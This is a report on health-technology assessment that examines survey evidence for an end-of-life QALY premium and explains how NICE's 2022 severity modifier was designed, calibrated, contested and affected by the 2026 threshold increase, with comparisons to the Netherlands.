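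Hansen and Kjær (2019), in *Disentangling public preferences for health gains at end-of-life*, used a wider set of comparisons. They asked 1,047 Danes to choose between gains near death and gains of similar size from prevention or from treating a temporary disease, the comparison that had favoured dying patients in Spain. Overall, they found no support for giving extra weight to gains near death, whether people chose for themselves or for society.

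In Sweden, *Measuring the end-of-life premium in cancer* (2018) did find a premium in what individuals would pay, but it was only 4 to 10 percent for people with six months left to live. A premium of that size would raise a threshold of £30,000 per QALY to between £31,200 and £33,000, whereas NICE allowed about £50,000 for end-of-life treatments.

Two small Dutch studies in the 2018 review also found no support for giving extra weight to life extension near death. In one of them, Stolk and colleagues (2005) asked 65 students, researchers and policymakers to compare ten medical conditions. Giving priority to patients with the shortest life expectancy predicted their rankings poorly. Severity, fair innings and proportional shortfall (the share of their remaining healthy life that patients lose to a disease) predicted them better.

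Asian studies lean toward extra weight near death, but they are older and less direct. The six-country survey by Shiroiwa and colleagues included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and people in all six countries said they would pay more for an extra year of their own life if they faced immediate death than if they had five years left. Shah's review also counts two South Korean studies as support, though one asked about the chance of dying within five years, a much longer period than NICE's. But in a later Japanese survey of 2,283 people, respondents would generally pay less per QALY near death than in other situations. The more recent *Preferences for End-of-Life Care Among Patients With Terminal Cancer in China* covers the care patients want for themselves, so it can't settle how much priority they should have over other people.

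The newer studies add a little to the evidence against a premium. The Danish surveys found none, and the premium in the Swedish survey is far too small to justify what NICE paid. They add only a little because both surveys that found no premium were Danish, and neither compared dying patients with people who have a long-term illness.

### More time or better time?

People can reject a premium for life extension near death and still care a great deal about how patients die. *No Time to Waste* (Quinn, Krahn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 51 studies with 53,981 participants and found that most patients, caregivers and members of the public put quality of life ahead of a slightly longer life when death is near. This is a separate question from the premium because it involves choosing between two benefits for a dying patient, not between a dying patient and someone else.

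In the Spanish surveys, palliative care had a much larger advantage over relief from a temporary illness than life extension did, and most people preferred palliative care to life extension when they compared the two directly, even though all the treatments produced the same number of QALYs. In the 2014 UK interviews, 58 percent favoured better quality of life for a patient with a year to live, 22 percent favoured more time, and the rest were indifferent. Hansen and Kjær's Danish respondents also gave more weight to quality. Respondents in the 2015 UK experiment, however, preferred life extension.

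NICE's rule covered only life-extending treatments, the reverse of what most of these people wanted. Because committees assumed normal health during the extra months, a drug with unpleasant side effects could receive the same credit as one without them.

Skedgel, Mott and colleagues (2024), in *A Longer Life or a Quality Death?*, asked 3,010 people in the UK to imagine they had no more than 12 months to live and to choose between descriptions of their remaining time. The descriptions varied in symptom control, anxiety, sense of control, dignity, relations with family and friends, and survival, which could be up to six months longer. Only about 13 percent of respondents belonged to a group that put survival well ahead of everything else. Most people gave survival little weight and tended to care more about things like dignity and family than about symptoms.

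The survey's choices were stark, which probably exaggerates the result. One option might offer six more months of life, and another a change from never having dignity to always having it. Few real treatments make that much difference to dignity, and survival might have mattered more if the survey had offered two extra years. Skedgel and colleagues also did not ask whether gains near death should count for more than other gains.

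Their findings suggest that a value weight may be the wrong remedy. NICE's standard questionnaire does not cover dignity or family relationships. If hospice care improves these but leaves mobility, pain and the other measured items unchanged, it adds no QALYs, so a weight of 1.7 has no effect. To give credit for such care, NICE would need to measure those benefits before deciding how much weight they deserve.

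The preference for quality is not universal either. Kenny, Street and Hall (2025), in *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness*, surveyed 1,502 Australian adults. Asked directly, 63 percent said they would prefer care that focused on comfort even if it meant a shorter life, while 26 percent would prefer care that extended life even with more pain. Respondents then made 15 choices, each time picking the best of three descriptions of the last months of hypothetical cancer patients who had chosen palliative care or chemotherapy. Each description gave the patient's time in hospital, time at home and how much they could do there.

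About 430 people seemed to answer at random. Kenny and colleagues sorted the other 1,070 into four groups:

- 33.5 percent favoured the longest survival, however the patient spent the time.
- 26.1 percent would accept a shorter life to avoid time in hospital or completely incapacitated at home, and were more inclined to choose palliative care for older patients.
- 22.5 percent strongly favoured palliative care at any age.
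- 17.9 percent strongly opposed it.

When people saw how many months of life each option offered, there was no longer a large majority for comfort. Just over half of those whose answers showed a pattern either wanted the longest survival or rejected palliative care. A health service that funded only comfort or only extra time would go against the choices of roughly half of them.

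## Why do surveys of similar people give different answers?

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from how researchers ask the question and how they turn the answers into a weight. National differences can't fully explain the mixed results in the 2018 review by Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, because studies within the UK disagree too.

### Two similar surveys with opposite conclusions

Rowen, Brazier and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting Societal Preferences for Weighting QALYs for Burden of Illness and End of Life*, concluded that the value of a QALY depends on whether the patient is near death. Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo had found little evidence of this in 2015. Yet the two surveys were very similar, and Tsuchiya worked on both. Rowen's team questioned 3,669 adults in the UK and Shah's questioned 3,969 in England and Wales, all through online panels. Each respondent made ten choices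 about whom the health service should treat, and could not answer "no preference". Both teams described patients by their life expectancy and quality of life without treatment, and by how much treatment would add to each. Both based their definition of the end of life on NICE's criteria for life expectancy and minimum gain.

Rowen's and Shah's survey results differ much less than their conclusions do. In these discrete choice experiments, a coefficient measures how strongly a feature affects people's choices. The coefficient for meeting the end-of-life definition was 0.521 in Rowen's survey and 0.373 in Shah's, and both were statistically significant. These coefficients imply that, between two otherwise equal patients, respondents would choose the one near death about 63 percent of the time in Rowen's survey and 59 percent in Shah's.

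Shah's team gave little weight to its end-of-life coefficient because the size of the gain mattered far more. The patients whom respondents were most likely to treat had an average of 2.27 years left, and those they were least likely to treat had 2.23. Rowen's team instead calculated how many QALYs the end-of-life label was worth. *Eliciting societal preferences for weighting QALYs according to burden of illness* (Rowen, Brazier and colleagues, 2014), the full report of the team's survey, divides the end-of-life coefficient by the coefficient for one QALY and gets about 3.3 QALYs. The same division for Shah's survey gives 0.16 QALYs.

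That twentyfold difference comes mainly from the treatments on offer. In Rowen's survey they added anything from 0.005 to 63 QALYs. When some patients could gain 60 years, one QALY more or less hardly affected people's choices, so it took several QALYs to match the end-of-life label. No treatment in Shah's survey added more than 3.5 QALYs. Rowen's own results vary in the same way, because each respondent saw only patients who would have lived for 5, 20, 40 or 80 more years if they had been healthy:

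| Survey | End-of-life coefficient | Coefficient for one QALY | Worth of the label in QALYs | Implied weight on a gain of 0.5 QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowen, 5 years | 0.871 | 1.628 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| Rowen, 20 years | 0.359 | 0.455 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| Rowen, 40 years | 0.479 | 0.190 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Rowen, 80 years | 0.152 | 0.088 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Rowen, everyone | 0.521 | 0.156 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Shah (QALYs from longer life in full health) | 0.373 | 2.394 | 0.16 | 1.3 |

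The figure for everyone in Rowen's survey is higher than the figure for any of the four groups, probably partly because it mixes them together. The figures in the last column also depend on the size of the gain, because Rowen's model adds the same 3.3 QALYs to every treatment near death, even one with almost no benefit. Rowen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. A committee weighting a drug that adds half a QALY could have used 1.3 from one survey or 7.7 from the other, although respondents in both favoured dying patients to a similar, modest degree.

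Even that modest preference may reflect both nearness to death and some respondents' dislike of spending money on very small gains. When Shah's team dropped the three-month minimum gain from the definition, the coefficient became small and statistically insignificant. Rowen's team used the same two-part definition, so its result is open to the same doubt.

Rowen's team also asked its respondents about priorities directly. When asked which patients the NHS should put first, 12 percent chose those expected to die soon, whose lives could be extended, and 88 percent chose those who would benefit most. These answers need not contradict the priority for dying patients implied by the respondents' own choices, because someone who gave dying patients a weight of 1.3 would usually still put the largest benefit first. When the alternative was equal priority for everybody, support for some priority rose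 to 45 percent in one question and 60 percent in another. Nearly all of those supporters attached a condition. In the first question it was that the patients would otherwise die before the natural end of their lives, and in the second that they would have reasonable health during the extra time.

### Paying for oneself and deciding for society

A person can sensibly give one answer when paying for their own health and another when deciding for the health service. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) describes one reason, the dead-anyway effect, in which someone who will probably die anyway gives up little by spending money.

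Suppose Ann and Bob have £100,000 each and no heirs, so that money is worth nothing to them once they are dead. Ann has a 99 percent chance of surviving the year and Bob has a 10 percent chance. A treatment would raise either person's chance by one percentage point. Suppose also that the value of being alive rises with the square root of wealth, so that each extra pound matters less to a richer person. The most that either would pay is the amount that leaves them no better or worse off on average:

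old chance × √100,000 = new chance × √(100,000 − payment)

Ann's chance of survival is 0.99 without the treatment and 1 with it, and she would pay £1,990 for it. Bob's chance would rise from 0.10 to 0.11, and he would pay about £17,400. The treatment adds 0.01 to the chance of survival in both cases, but Bob would pay almost nine times as much. This is rational, since if he kept the money, there is a 90 percent chance that he would never use it.

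Now suppose the health service pays. Treating 100 people like Ann saves one life on average, and so does treating 100 people like Bob. The money comes from taxpayers, most of whom will live and could use it for other things. A health service that followed willingness to pay would still spend almost nine times as much to save a life in Bob's group. Pratt and Zeckhauser propose asking what people would choose before they knew their wealth or their risk. On these figures, someone who didn't know whether they would be Ann or Bob would have no reason to pay more for one treatment than for the other.

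Pratt and Zeckhauser also describe an opposing effect, the high-payment effect. The more people spend on treatment, the poorer they become and the more each remaining pound matters to them. When a treatment removes a large share of the risk, this can outweigh the dead-anyway effect. But the high-payment effect disappears when society pays, because the patient is no poorer afterwards.

The dead-anyway effect can also reverse. In *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, Breyer and Felder (2002) consider people who care about their heirs and whose wealth is mostly future earnings, which disappear when they die. Such a parent may think that savings would matter more to the family after the parent dies. A higher initial risk of dying then reduces what the parent would pay to lower that risk. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 survey in which people usually offered more when their initial risk was smaller.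 There is therefore no standard correction for turning personal willingness to pay into a weight for a shared budget.

### Changing one feature at a time

In an experiment published in 2019, Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo tested how much such features matter. They asked 2,401 UK adults whether the health service should treat a 49-year-old with one year to live or a 45-year-old with five. Both patients were in full health and had just learned their diagnosis. Both would die at 50 without treatment, and treatment would give either of them one more year.

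The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of six versions, three with diagrams and three without. Within each set of three, one version made people choose a patient, one let them answer that they had no preference, and one let them answer that both patients should have an equal chance, as in a coin toss. Anyone who chose a patient then had to say how much shorter that patient's gain would need to be for the two options to be equally good. In the versions that forced a choice, the researchers counted people as having no preference if they left the gain at 12 months.

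All respondents also answered variations on the question. In the last one, they imagined having an equal chance of being either patient and chose which treatment they would want available.

| Version of the question | Treat the patient with 1 year left | No preference or equal chance | Treat the patient with 5 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose a patient | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| May answer "no preference" | 30% | 37% | 33% |
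| May answer "equal chance" | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| With diagrams | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| Without diagrams | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| Asked first | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Asked later | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| Dying patient is 69, not 49 | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| Dying patient has known for 5 years | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Choosing for oneself | 18% | 40% | 41% |

The dying patient was the most popular choice when people had to pick someone, but the least popular when they could opt out. Rowen's team had argued that forcing undecided people to choose would only add random noise. In this experiment, it seems to have slightly raised the share choosing the dying patient. Among people with a preference, 53 percent chose that patient in the versions without an opt-out, compared with 48 percent when "no preference" was an option and 45 percent when "equal chance" was.

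Even 53 percent is well below the 2015 survey's prediction. Its coefficients imply that about 66 percent of choices between two patients with these prospects would go to the one with a year left. The 2015 survey did not give the patients' ages, which may explain some of the difference.

"No preference" and "equal chance" lead to the same treatment decisions, but people chose "equal chance" more often. Someone who chooses "equal chance" may believe strongly that both patients deserve the same chance, while someone with no preference may not mind what happens. The equal budget splits in the British and Australian surveys could reflect either attitude.

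Diagrams made almost no difference to support for the dying patient, but they affected answers to another question, in which both patients had a year to live at half of full health. Without diagrams, 44 percent would restore one patient to full health and 22 percent would give the other an extra year. With diagrams, the figures were 37 and 29 percent. This may help explain why respondents in the 2015 survey, which used diagrams, preferred longer life, while most other surveys found a preference for better quality of life.

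Age had the largest effect. Of the 765 people who chose the dying patient when that patient was 49, 492 switched to the other patient when the dying one was 69. Many people think age is a good reason to treat patients differently, so this switch, unlike the effect of a diagram, isn't a sign of unreliable answers. If a survey leaves age out, respondents may imagine different ages.

The question about respondents' own health did not involve money. Willingness-to-pay surveys usually find high values for time near death, but here support for the end-of-life treatment fell from 32 to 18 percent when people chose for themselves. The high values may therefore come from asking about money rather than from asking about people's own lives. However, this is only one question, which Shah's team admits was contrived, and it always came last and had no diagram. Among people who had seen no diagrams and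 could answer "no preference" throughout, support still fell from 32 to 17 percent.

### Do people make up their preferences during the survey?

Few people have ever had to decide how many months of life for one stranger are worth a year for another. They may have no answer until a researcher asks, and then form one from the details of the question. Psychologists call preferences formed this way "constructed preferences." A committee that adopts a value weight based on them is partly adopting the researcher's choice of wording.

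This worry is most serious for the size of the weight. In the 2019 experiment, people who chose the dying patient most often answered that a gain of six months would make the two options equally good. This implies a weight of 2, because six months for that patient would count as much as 12 for the other. But six months was also the middle of the list of answers, and many people may have chosen it for that reason. When the researchers asked about a 50 percent improvement in quality of life, for which the list had no midpoint, people spread their answers more evenly.

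Answers to general statements were no more reliable. The researchers twice asked people whether they agreed that the health service should give priority to extending the lives of patients expected to die soon. Agreement was 44 percent when the statement appeared beside others about treating everyone equally or favouring the largest benefit, and 51 percent when it appeared beside statements about quality of life. About one person in ten agreed once and disagreed once. More than a third agreed with all three of a set of statements that the researchers had written to be incompatible: that the priority for dying patients should be longer life, that it should be better quality of life, and that the two should be equal.

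Defenders of surveys can answer that careful design removes some of this instability, for example by identifying respondents who aren't paying attention. In the 2019 experiment, about 8 percent of respondents would rather give six months to one patient than 12 months to an otherwise identical one. In the main question, 55 percent of this group chose the dying patient. Excluding the group lowers overall support for that patient from 31.9 to 29.9 percent.

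Rowen's team showed respondents a video and gave them practice questions with feedback, but 1,422 people still seemed to misunderstand the task. They chose patients who would have the better life overall, even though the other patients were worse off and would gain more from treatment. Some were probably choosing the life they would want for themselves. Removing all 1,422 changed the results for severity considerably, but the end-of-life coefficient stayed positive and significant.

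Some results also held in all six versions of the 2019 experiment. The dying patient never won a majority, most people preferred to treat the 45-year-old over the 69-year-old, and improving a dying patient's quality of life had more support than extending their life. We would expect this if people have firm views on some questions and weak views on others. Wording can change the result when people are almost indifferent between two patients, but it doesn't lead many to choose a 69-year-old over a 45-year-old.

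People can also give mixed answers because they care about several things at once, rather than because they are confused. Only 31 of the 2,401 respondents made choices that fully matched NICE's end-of-life policy, and only 16 consistently treated all QALYs as equal. Neither rule takes account of everything most people seem to care about, including age, quality of life and time to prepare for death.

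Follow-up questions can reveal what people meant, but they can also confuse people and may affect their later answers. In the pilot for the 2019 experiment, three of ten people found the question about shortening the gain confusing. In the main survey, people who could opt out did so more often as they went on, perhaps because they had learned that opting out let them skip that question. A single questionnaire also can't show whether people would change their minds after discussing the choice with others.

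*Techniques for eliciting societal preferences for “severity” for use in health technology assessments* (Keetharuth, Mukuria and colleagues, 2024) is a review written to advise NICE on future research. It covers four methods: discrete choice experiments, person trade-offs, benefit trade-offs (which ask how large one patient's gain must be to equal another's) and social willingness to pay (which asks what people would pay for other people's treatment). The reviewers then consulted 14 experts from universities, think tanks, NICE and the health department. According to the *Plain English Summary* from EEPRU, the Sheffield and York research unit that carried out the review, the experts thought the first three methods were the most promising and were unsure about social willingness to pay.

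The experts advised NICE not to prescribe a method. They wanted it to set standards for any study, including a representative sample, checks on data quality and tasks people can understand. They also wanted researchers to interview people to make sure the resulting weights reflect what those people prefer. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle which method gives the right number. The experts were giving their opinions, and the three methods they agreed were promising could still produce different weights.

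Rowen, Tsuchiya and Wailoo have since joined the same project to estimate new severity weights for NICE. According to EEPRU's *Theme 2*, they will survey a representative sample of the public in England and use qualitative research to find out why people answer as they do.

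## Why did NICE replace the premium in 2022, and where did the new weights come from?

NICE replaced the end-of-life premium because it found stronger evidence of public support for treating severe illness than for extending life near death. It had no good evidence of how large a weight the public wanted, so it chose weights that would cost about as much as the old rule.

NICE gave its reasons in a 2021 consultation paper, *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes*. Its summary says there is "no evidence" that society values treatments at the end of life over others. That is too strong, since eight of the 23 studies in Shah's 2018 review were consistent with a premium, and the paper's detailed discussion refers to "limited evidence". NICE also thought a severity rule would be fairer, because the premium had mainly helped cancer drugs.

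NICE admitted that research had also not yet established how much health other patients should lose so that severely ill patients can get extra weight. It called for a major study, but thought the case against the old rule was too strong to justify waiting for the results. The severity modifier, which NICE called a pragmatic approach, took effect in January 2022.

### Absolute and proportional shortfall

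NICE defines severity as the future health that patients lose to a disease under current care. Let H be the QALYs that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect over the rest of their lives, and let C be the QALYs that patients can expect with current NHS treatment. Then:

absolute shortfall = H − C

proportional shortfall = (H − C) ÷ H

Each measure has two cut-offs:

| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
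|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 95% or more |

If the two measures point to different weights, the committee uses the higher one. Four invented patients show how this works:

| Patient | H | C | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, about a year to live | 19 | 0.7 | 18.3 | 96% | 1.7 |
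| Aged 85, about a year to live | 4 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 83% | 1 |
| Aged 35, serious long-term illness | 19 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 66% | 1.2 |
| Aged 70, a few months to live | 9 | 0.3 | 8.7 | 97% | 1.7 |

The first two patients would have had the same claim to the end-of-life premium, which was one of the objections to it. The severity modifier gives them different weights. The third patient could never have qualified for the premium but now receives some extra weight.

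The weights for the last two patients are harder to justify. The 70-year-old loses 8.7 QALYs and gets a weight of 1.7, while the 35-year-old loses 12.5 and gets 1.2. People who judge severity by the amount of health lost will think this is backwards, while those who judge it by the share of remaining health lost will think it is right. NICE avoided choosing between these views by using whichever measure gives the higher weight.

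The QALYs in both formulas are discounted, so health counts for less the further away it is. At NICE's rate of 3.5 percent a year, a year of full health 20 years from now counts as about half a QALY. This shrinks the absolute shortfall of young patients, who have the most distant health to lose. NICE concluded in the same review that the evidence favoured 1.5 percent, but kept 3.5 percent because of the wider effects on spending. At the lower rate, more young patients would have passed the cut-offs of 12 and 18.

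Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues calculate in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (2025) that from about the age of 62 even a healthy person can expect fewer than 12 discounted QALYs, so older patients can qualify only through proportional shortfall. In the pre-2022 decisions they examined, absolute shortfall exceeded 18 QALYs only where patients were under 20 when treatment began. The end-of-life premium, by contrast, had gone almost entirely to treatments for people over 40.

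The cut-offs also create jumps in the weight. Suppose healthy people of a patient's age can expect 10 QALYs. If current care provides 0.50 QALYs, the proportional shortfall is 95 percent and the weight is 1.7. If it provides 0.51, the weight falls to 1.2. At the £30,000 threshold that applied in 2022, that difference of about four days in full health would have lowered the highest acceptable cost per QALY from £51,000 to £36,000.

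### Fitting the weights to the old rule

To set the numbers, NICE went back to 364 decisions that it had made between 2011 and 2019 and for which it could calculate the shortfalls. It then worked out which weight each treatment would have received under the new rule:

| Past decisions | Total | Weight of 1.7 | Weight of 1.2 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the end-of-life criteria | 65 | 14 | 44 | 7 |
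| Other cancer treatments | 88 | 12 | 33 | 43 |
| Other treatments | 211 | 4 | 34 | 173 |
| All | 364 | 30 | 111 | 223 |

Under the old rule, 65 decisions had a weight of 1.7 and 299 had a weight of 1, so the average was:

(65 × 1.7 + 299 × 1) ÷ 364 = 1.125

Under the new one, it would have been:

(30 × 1.7 + 111 × 1.2 + 223 × 1) ÷ 364 = 1.119

NICE called this "opportunity cost neutral". It reasoned that if the average weight stayed the same, the NHS would give up about as much health elsewhere as before.

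Many other weights would have passed the same test. NICE consulted on a second option, with weights of 1.25 and 1.5, which gave an average of 1.117. A single weight of 1.32 for all 141 severe cases would also have worked, as would a weight of 2.5 for the 30 most severe cases and no extra weight for the other 111. These options reflect very different views about how much more a severe illness should count than a moderate one. The calculation fixes only the total, so it can't be used to choose between them.

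The total doesn't come from public preferences either. It depends on how many drugs happened to qualify for the premium in those years, and on the limit of about £50,000 per QALY that had emerged from committee decisions. NICE considered changing the total, but decided that a larger one would take more from other patients and a smaller one would undervalue severe illness compared with the old rule. Keeping it the same was a reasonable way to avoid disruption, but it meant that NICE kept the size of the old premium in a policy it had introduced because the evidence for that premium was weak.

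NICE chose the cut-offs by judgement, considering how many cancer and non-cancer treatments would qualify and its experience with the old rule. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* criticises NICE for giving little explanation of how it chose the cut-offs and weights.

An average per decision is also a crude measure of cost. It counts a drug for 200 people the same as a drug for 20,000. Suppose NICE moved a weight of 1.7 from the first drug to the second. The average would not change, but the NHS could pay a higher price for 100 times as many patients. Wailoo and colleagues call the method a "pragmatic simplification" that treats every decision as equally costly.

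### Which treatments gained and which lost

The new rule gives extra weight to more treatments, but less to most of those that had the premium. Of the 364 past decisions, 39 percent would have received a weight above 1, compared with 18 percent under the old rule. But the weight for 44 of the 65 end-of-life treatments would have dropped from 1.7 to 1.2. NICE had recommended 25 of those 44 for routine use at a known cost per QALY, and calculated that about 19 of the 25 could have lost their recommendation unless companies cut their prices.

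Seven end-of-life treatments would have received no extra weight. NICE gives the example of advanced melanoma, where patients may have less than two years to live, but their quality of life can stay good for most of that time, so they can lose less than 85 percent of their expected health.

Wailoo and colleagues used a larger sample that added 100 decisions from just before and just after that period. Of the 81 decisions that met the end-of-life criteria, 91 percent would have kept some extra weight, but few would have kept all of it. Njoroge, Walton and Hodgson (2024), in *Understanding the NICE severity premium*, found a lower figure using 138 more recent cases and only public documents. Of 46 end-of-life cases, 37 (80 percent) would have kept a weight above 1, and only five would have kept the full 1.7.

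Cancer drugs still benefit most. They made up 45 of the 57 cases that Njoroge and colleagues expected to qualify, and no treatment for another disease reached the 1.7 weight. In NICE's own sample, cancer drugs would have received roughly three-quarters of all the extra weight. NICE wanted to spread the benefit more widely and has partly done so, as treatments for cystic fibrosis and hepatitis D have since qualified. But chronic conditions that people think of as severe may not qualify. A disease that halves a patient's quality of life for decades produces a proportional shortfall of only 50 percent, and the absolute shortfall may not reach 12 QALYs.

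### Has the new rule cost the same?

By 2023 NICE's committees seemed to be using the modifier less than NICE had expected, and drug companies complained. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), a paper for its Board, concluded that the modifier was working as intended and should not change, and the Board agreed.

Wailoo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing 464 decisions from before the change with 91 from after it. They report an average weight of 1.116 for the earlier decisions and 1.125 for the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. NICE funded the study, and four of its six authors work there, including Koonal Shah, who had led the 2018 review. The team also had access to confidential data that outside researchers lack.

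The figure of 1.116 is easy to misread. It is the average that the earlier treatments would have had under the severity modifier, which did not exist at the time. Their average under the end-of-life rule was 1.122. The Board paper gives the other figures needed for a full comparison, including averages per topic, where a topic is a whole appraisal that may contain separate decisions for different groups of patients:

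| Sample | Average weight under the old rule | Average weight under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 464 decisions, 2009–2021 | 1.122 | 1.116 |
| 91 decisions, 2022–2024 | 1.169 | 1.125 |
| 269 topics, 2009–2021 | 1.157 | 1.139 |
| 62 topics, 2022–2024 | not given | 1.102 |

NICE compares 1.122 with 1.125 and finds no change. This comparison is right if the aim is to keep the extra weight at its historical level. But the later sample contained more treatments for people near death, and NICE estimates that the old rule would have given those 91 decisions an average weight of 1.169, so the new rule gives them about a quarter less extra weight than the old one would have. NICE thinks 1.169 is probably too high, because its staff had to judge after the fact which treatments would have qualified.

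The average weight per topic fell from 1.157 to 1.102. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which also counts by topic, puts the new average at 1.092. Nine of the 70 topics in its sample were simple cost comparisons, which cannot receive a weight. Without them, its average would be about 1.11, close to NICE's figure. NICE and the industry therefore disagree mostly about whether to count decisions or topics. NICE prefers decisions because it used them to design the rule. That is consistent, but neither count measures NHS spending.

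The sample is also too small to be conclusive. NICE estimates that it would need more than 400 decisions under the new rule to detect a difference of 0.05, and it had 91. The average was 1.103 in March 2024 and 1.125 four months later, after only 23 more decisions. Quarterly averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.35. NICE has promised to investigate if the running average stays below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

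Lower weights don't seem to have led to more rejections. NICE recommended 20 of the 22 treatments that would probably have met the old criteria, although 14 of the 22 received a weight of only 1.2. Its approval rate rose from 75 to 80 percent for cancer treatments and from 88 to 90 percent for others. The overall rate rose only from 82.5 to 83.5 percent because the later sample contained more cancer treatments, which NICE rejects more often. One likely explanation is that companies accepted lower prices, in which case the new rule saved money without denying patients the drugs. These figures don't show whether companies decided not to offer some drugs to the NHS.

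### Objections from industry, patients and philosophers

NICE received 157 responses to its 2021 proposals, 44 percent of them from industry and 31 percent from patient organisations. According to NICE's *Methods proposals second consultation response* (2022), respondents broadly liked the idea of a severity modifier but thought the cut-offs were too high and the weights too low. Some warned that patients would lose access to drugs the old rule would have allowed. Others feared the new one would discriminate against people over 75, because few of their diseases would qualify.

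Cancer drugs have caused the sharpest disputes. The House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee held an inquiry into NICE's appraisal of one of them, Enhertu, and Wailoo and colleagues cite the inquiry as an example of concern about the modifier's effect on particular drugs. NICE responds to such complaints by saying that it could not give weight to more diseases at the same total cost without giving some drugs less.

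Companies almost unanimously rejected the requirement to keep the cost the same. They argue that the NHS wouldn't bear any extra cost, because they have agreed to a cap on its spending on branded medicines and repay anything above it. In the ABPI's *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions*, Paul Catchpole urged the government to let NICE apply the modifier "more ambitiously". The ABPI also cites a survey it funded, conducted by the Office of Health Economics, in which the public favoured lower cut-offs.

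The argument about the cap is too broad, because if extra spending on branded medicines cost the NHS nothing, NICE would have no reason to apply a threshold to any of them, whether or not the disease was severe. The cap is also negotiated, so companies that expect to repay more can ask for a higher one next time. NICE replies that a larger modifier would displace more care, and that it needs the health department's agreement to adopt methods that raise costs. It also points out that over a third of decisions already receive extra weight, and that lowering the cut-offs would make the exception even more common.

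Some academics think NICE already gives extra weight too often. *NICE's new methods* notes that NICE reserves this weight for "exceptional circumstances" but applied the end-of-life premium in 19 percent of its appraisals between 2011 and 2019. The severity modifier applies in 35 percent of decisions, roughly double that share. Other patients need not lose any more as a result if the average weight stays the same, but it is hard to describe such a common adjustment as exceptional.

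Philosophers have questioned whether severity should count at all, and Daniel Hausman comes close to rejecting it as a morally relevant consideration in setting health priorities. If he is right, public support for a severity weight would be evidence of a common mistake, which better surveys would only measure more precisely. But people can use "severe" to mean several things, such as being in great pain, being close to death or having a worse life than others. Some of these may matter even though the word is vague, but the vagueness makes it hard to know whether people who say they favour the severely ill have NICE's definition in mind.

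*Severity and death* examines that definition, starting from the view that death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had. On this view, death is worse the more good life it takes away, which supports absolute shortfall. The paper argues that no current theory of why death is bad supports proportional shortfall. In NICE's sample from before 2022, however, the weight of 1.7 came far more often from proportional than from absolute shortfall. NICE can answer that proportional shortfall is meant to recognise life-threatening illness in people who have less health left to lose, and that using absolute shortfall alone would exclude almost everyone over 62. That argument is about fairness between age groups, which a theory of why death is bad may not be able to settle.

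### The higher threshold in 2026

While NICE was holding the average severity weight steady, the government confirmed in December 2025 that the standard threshold for new medicines would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. The £100,000–£300,000 range for ultra-rare diseases stayed the same. The increase was part of a trade agreement with the United States, which had threatened retaliatory trade measures. Drug companies had also warned that they would move investment elsewhere. The government argued that the higher threshold would give patients faster access to new medicines and support investment in the life sciences.

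The new range applies to appraisals already under way in April 2026 and to later ones, but NICE will not automatically reopen old rejections. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. The weights of 1.2 and 1.7 have not changed, so the highest price per QALY is now £42,000 for treatments in the middle group and £59,500 for those in the top group. The limit for the most severe conditions is now higher than it was under the end-of-life rule.

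Raising the top of the range from £30,000 to £35,000 has the same effect on a new medicine as multiplying its QALYs by 1.17. That is more than the average severity weight of 1.125, whose cost NICE had been careful to control, and it applies whether or not the patients are severely ill. It adds no weight to the QALYs of patients who lose care to pay for the medicine.

According to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher, health economists at the University of York, assumed that the US agreement would add £1 billion a year to NHS spending on new medicines. They estimated that displacing other patients' care to fund this would lead to about 4,500 more deaths and nearly 120,000 lost QALYs each year. These estimates cover the whole agreement, which also changes the rebates that companies pay, so we can't attribute all of the losses to the threshold. The QALY estimate implies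 that the NHS can produce a QALY for about £8,300. At Claxton and colleagues' earlier estimate of £12,936, the same £1 billion would displace about 77,000 QALYs.

New medicines would restore some of that health. How much depends on whether the NHS uses the money to buy medicines it would otherwise have refused or only pays more for those it would have bought anyway. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues expect companies to raise prices towards the new limit, and object that the government published no assessment of the health that other patients would lose.

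Drug companies want the threshold to go higher still. When asked about a call for this from AstraZeneca's chief executive, the health department said it had no plans for further changes, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). The same document says that the main phase of the new survey on severity weights, research that NICE described as critical in 2021, began in January 2026. The final report is due by the end of 2027, almost six years after the current weights took effect. If the study supports larger weights, NICE will still need the department's agreement to adopt any that would raise NHS costs.

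## How do other countries weight severity and nearness to death?

The Netherlands and Norway also pay more per QALY when patients are severely ill, but neither bases its limits on nearness to death itself. The Netherlands measures severity by the share of future health that patients lose, while Norway measures it by the amount, so the same patient can qualify for the highest limit in one country and the lowest in the other.

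### The Netherlands

Zorginstituut Nederland, which advises the Dutch health minister on what basic insurance should cover, accepts up to €20,000 per QALY if patients lose 10 to 40 percent of their expected future health, €50,000 if they lose 41 to 70 percent, and €80,000 if they lose more. If they lose less than 10 percent, it does not in principle consider a treatment for funding, according to Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*. The limits match those an advisory council proposed in 2006.

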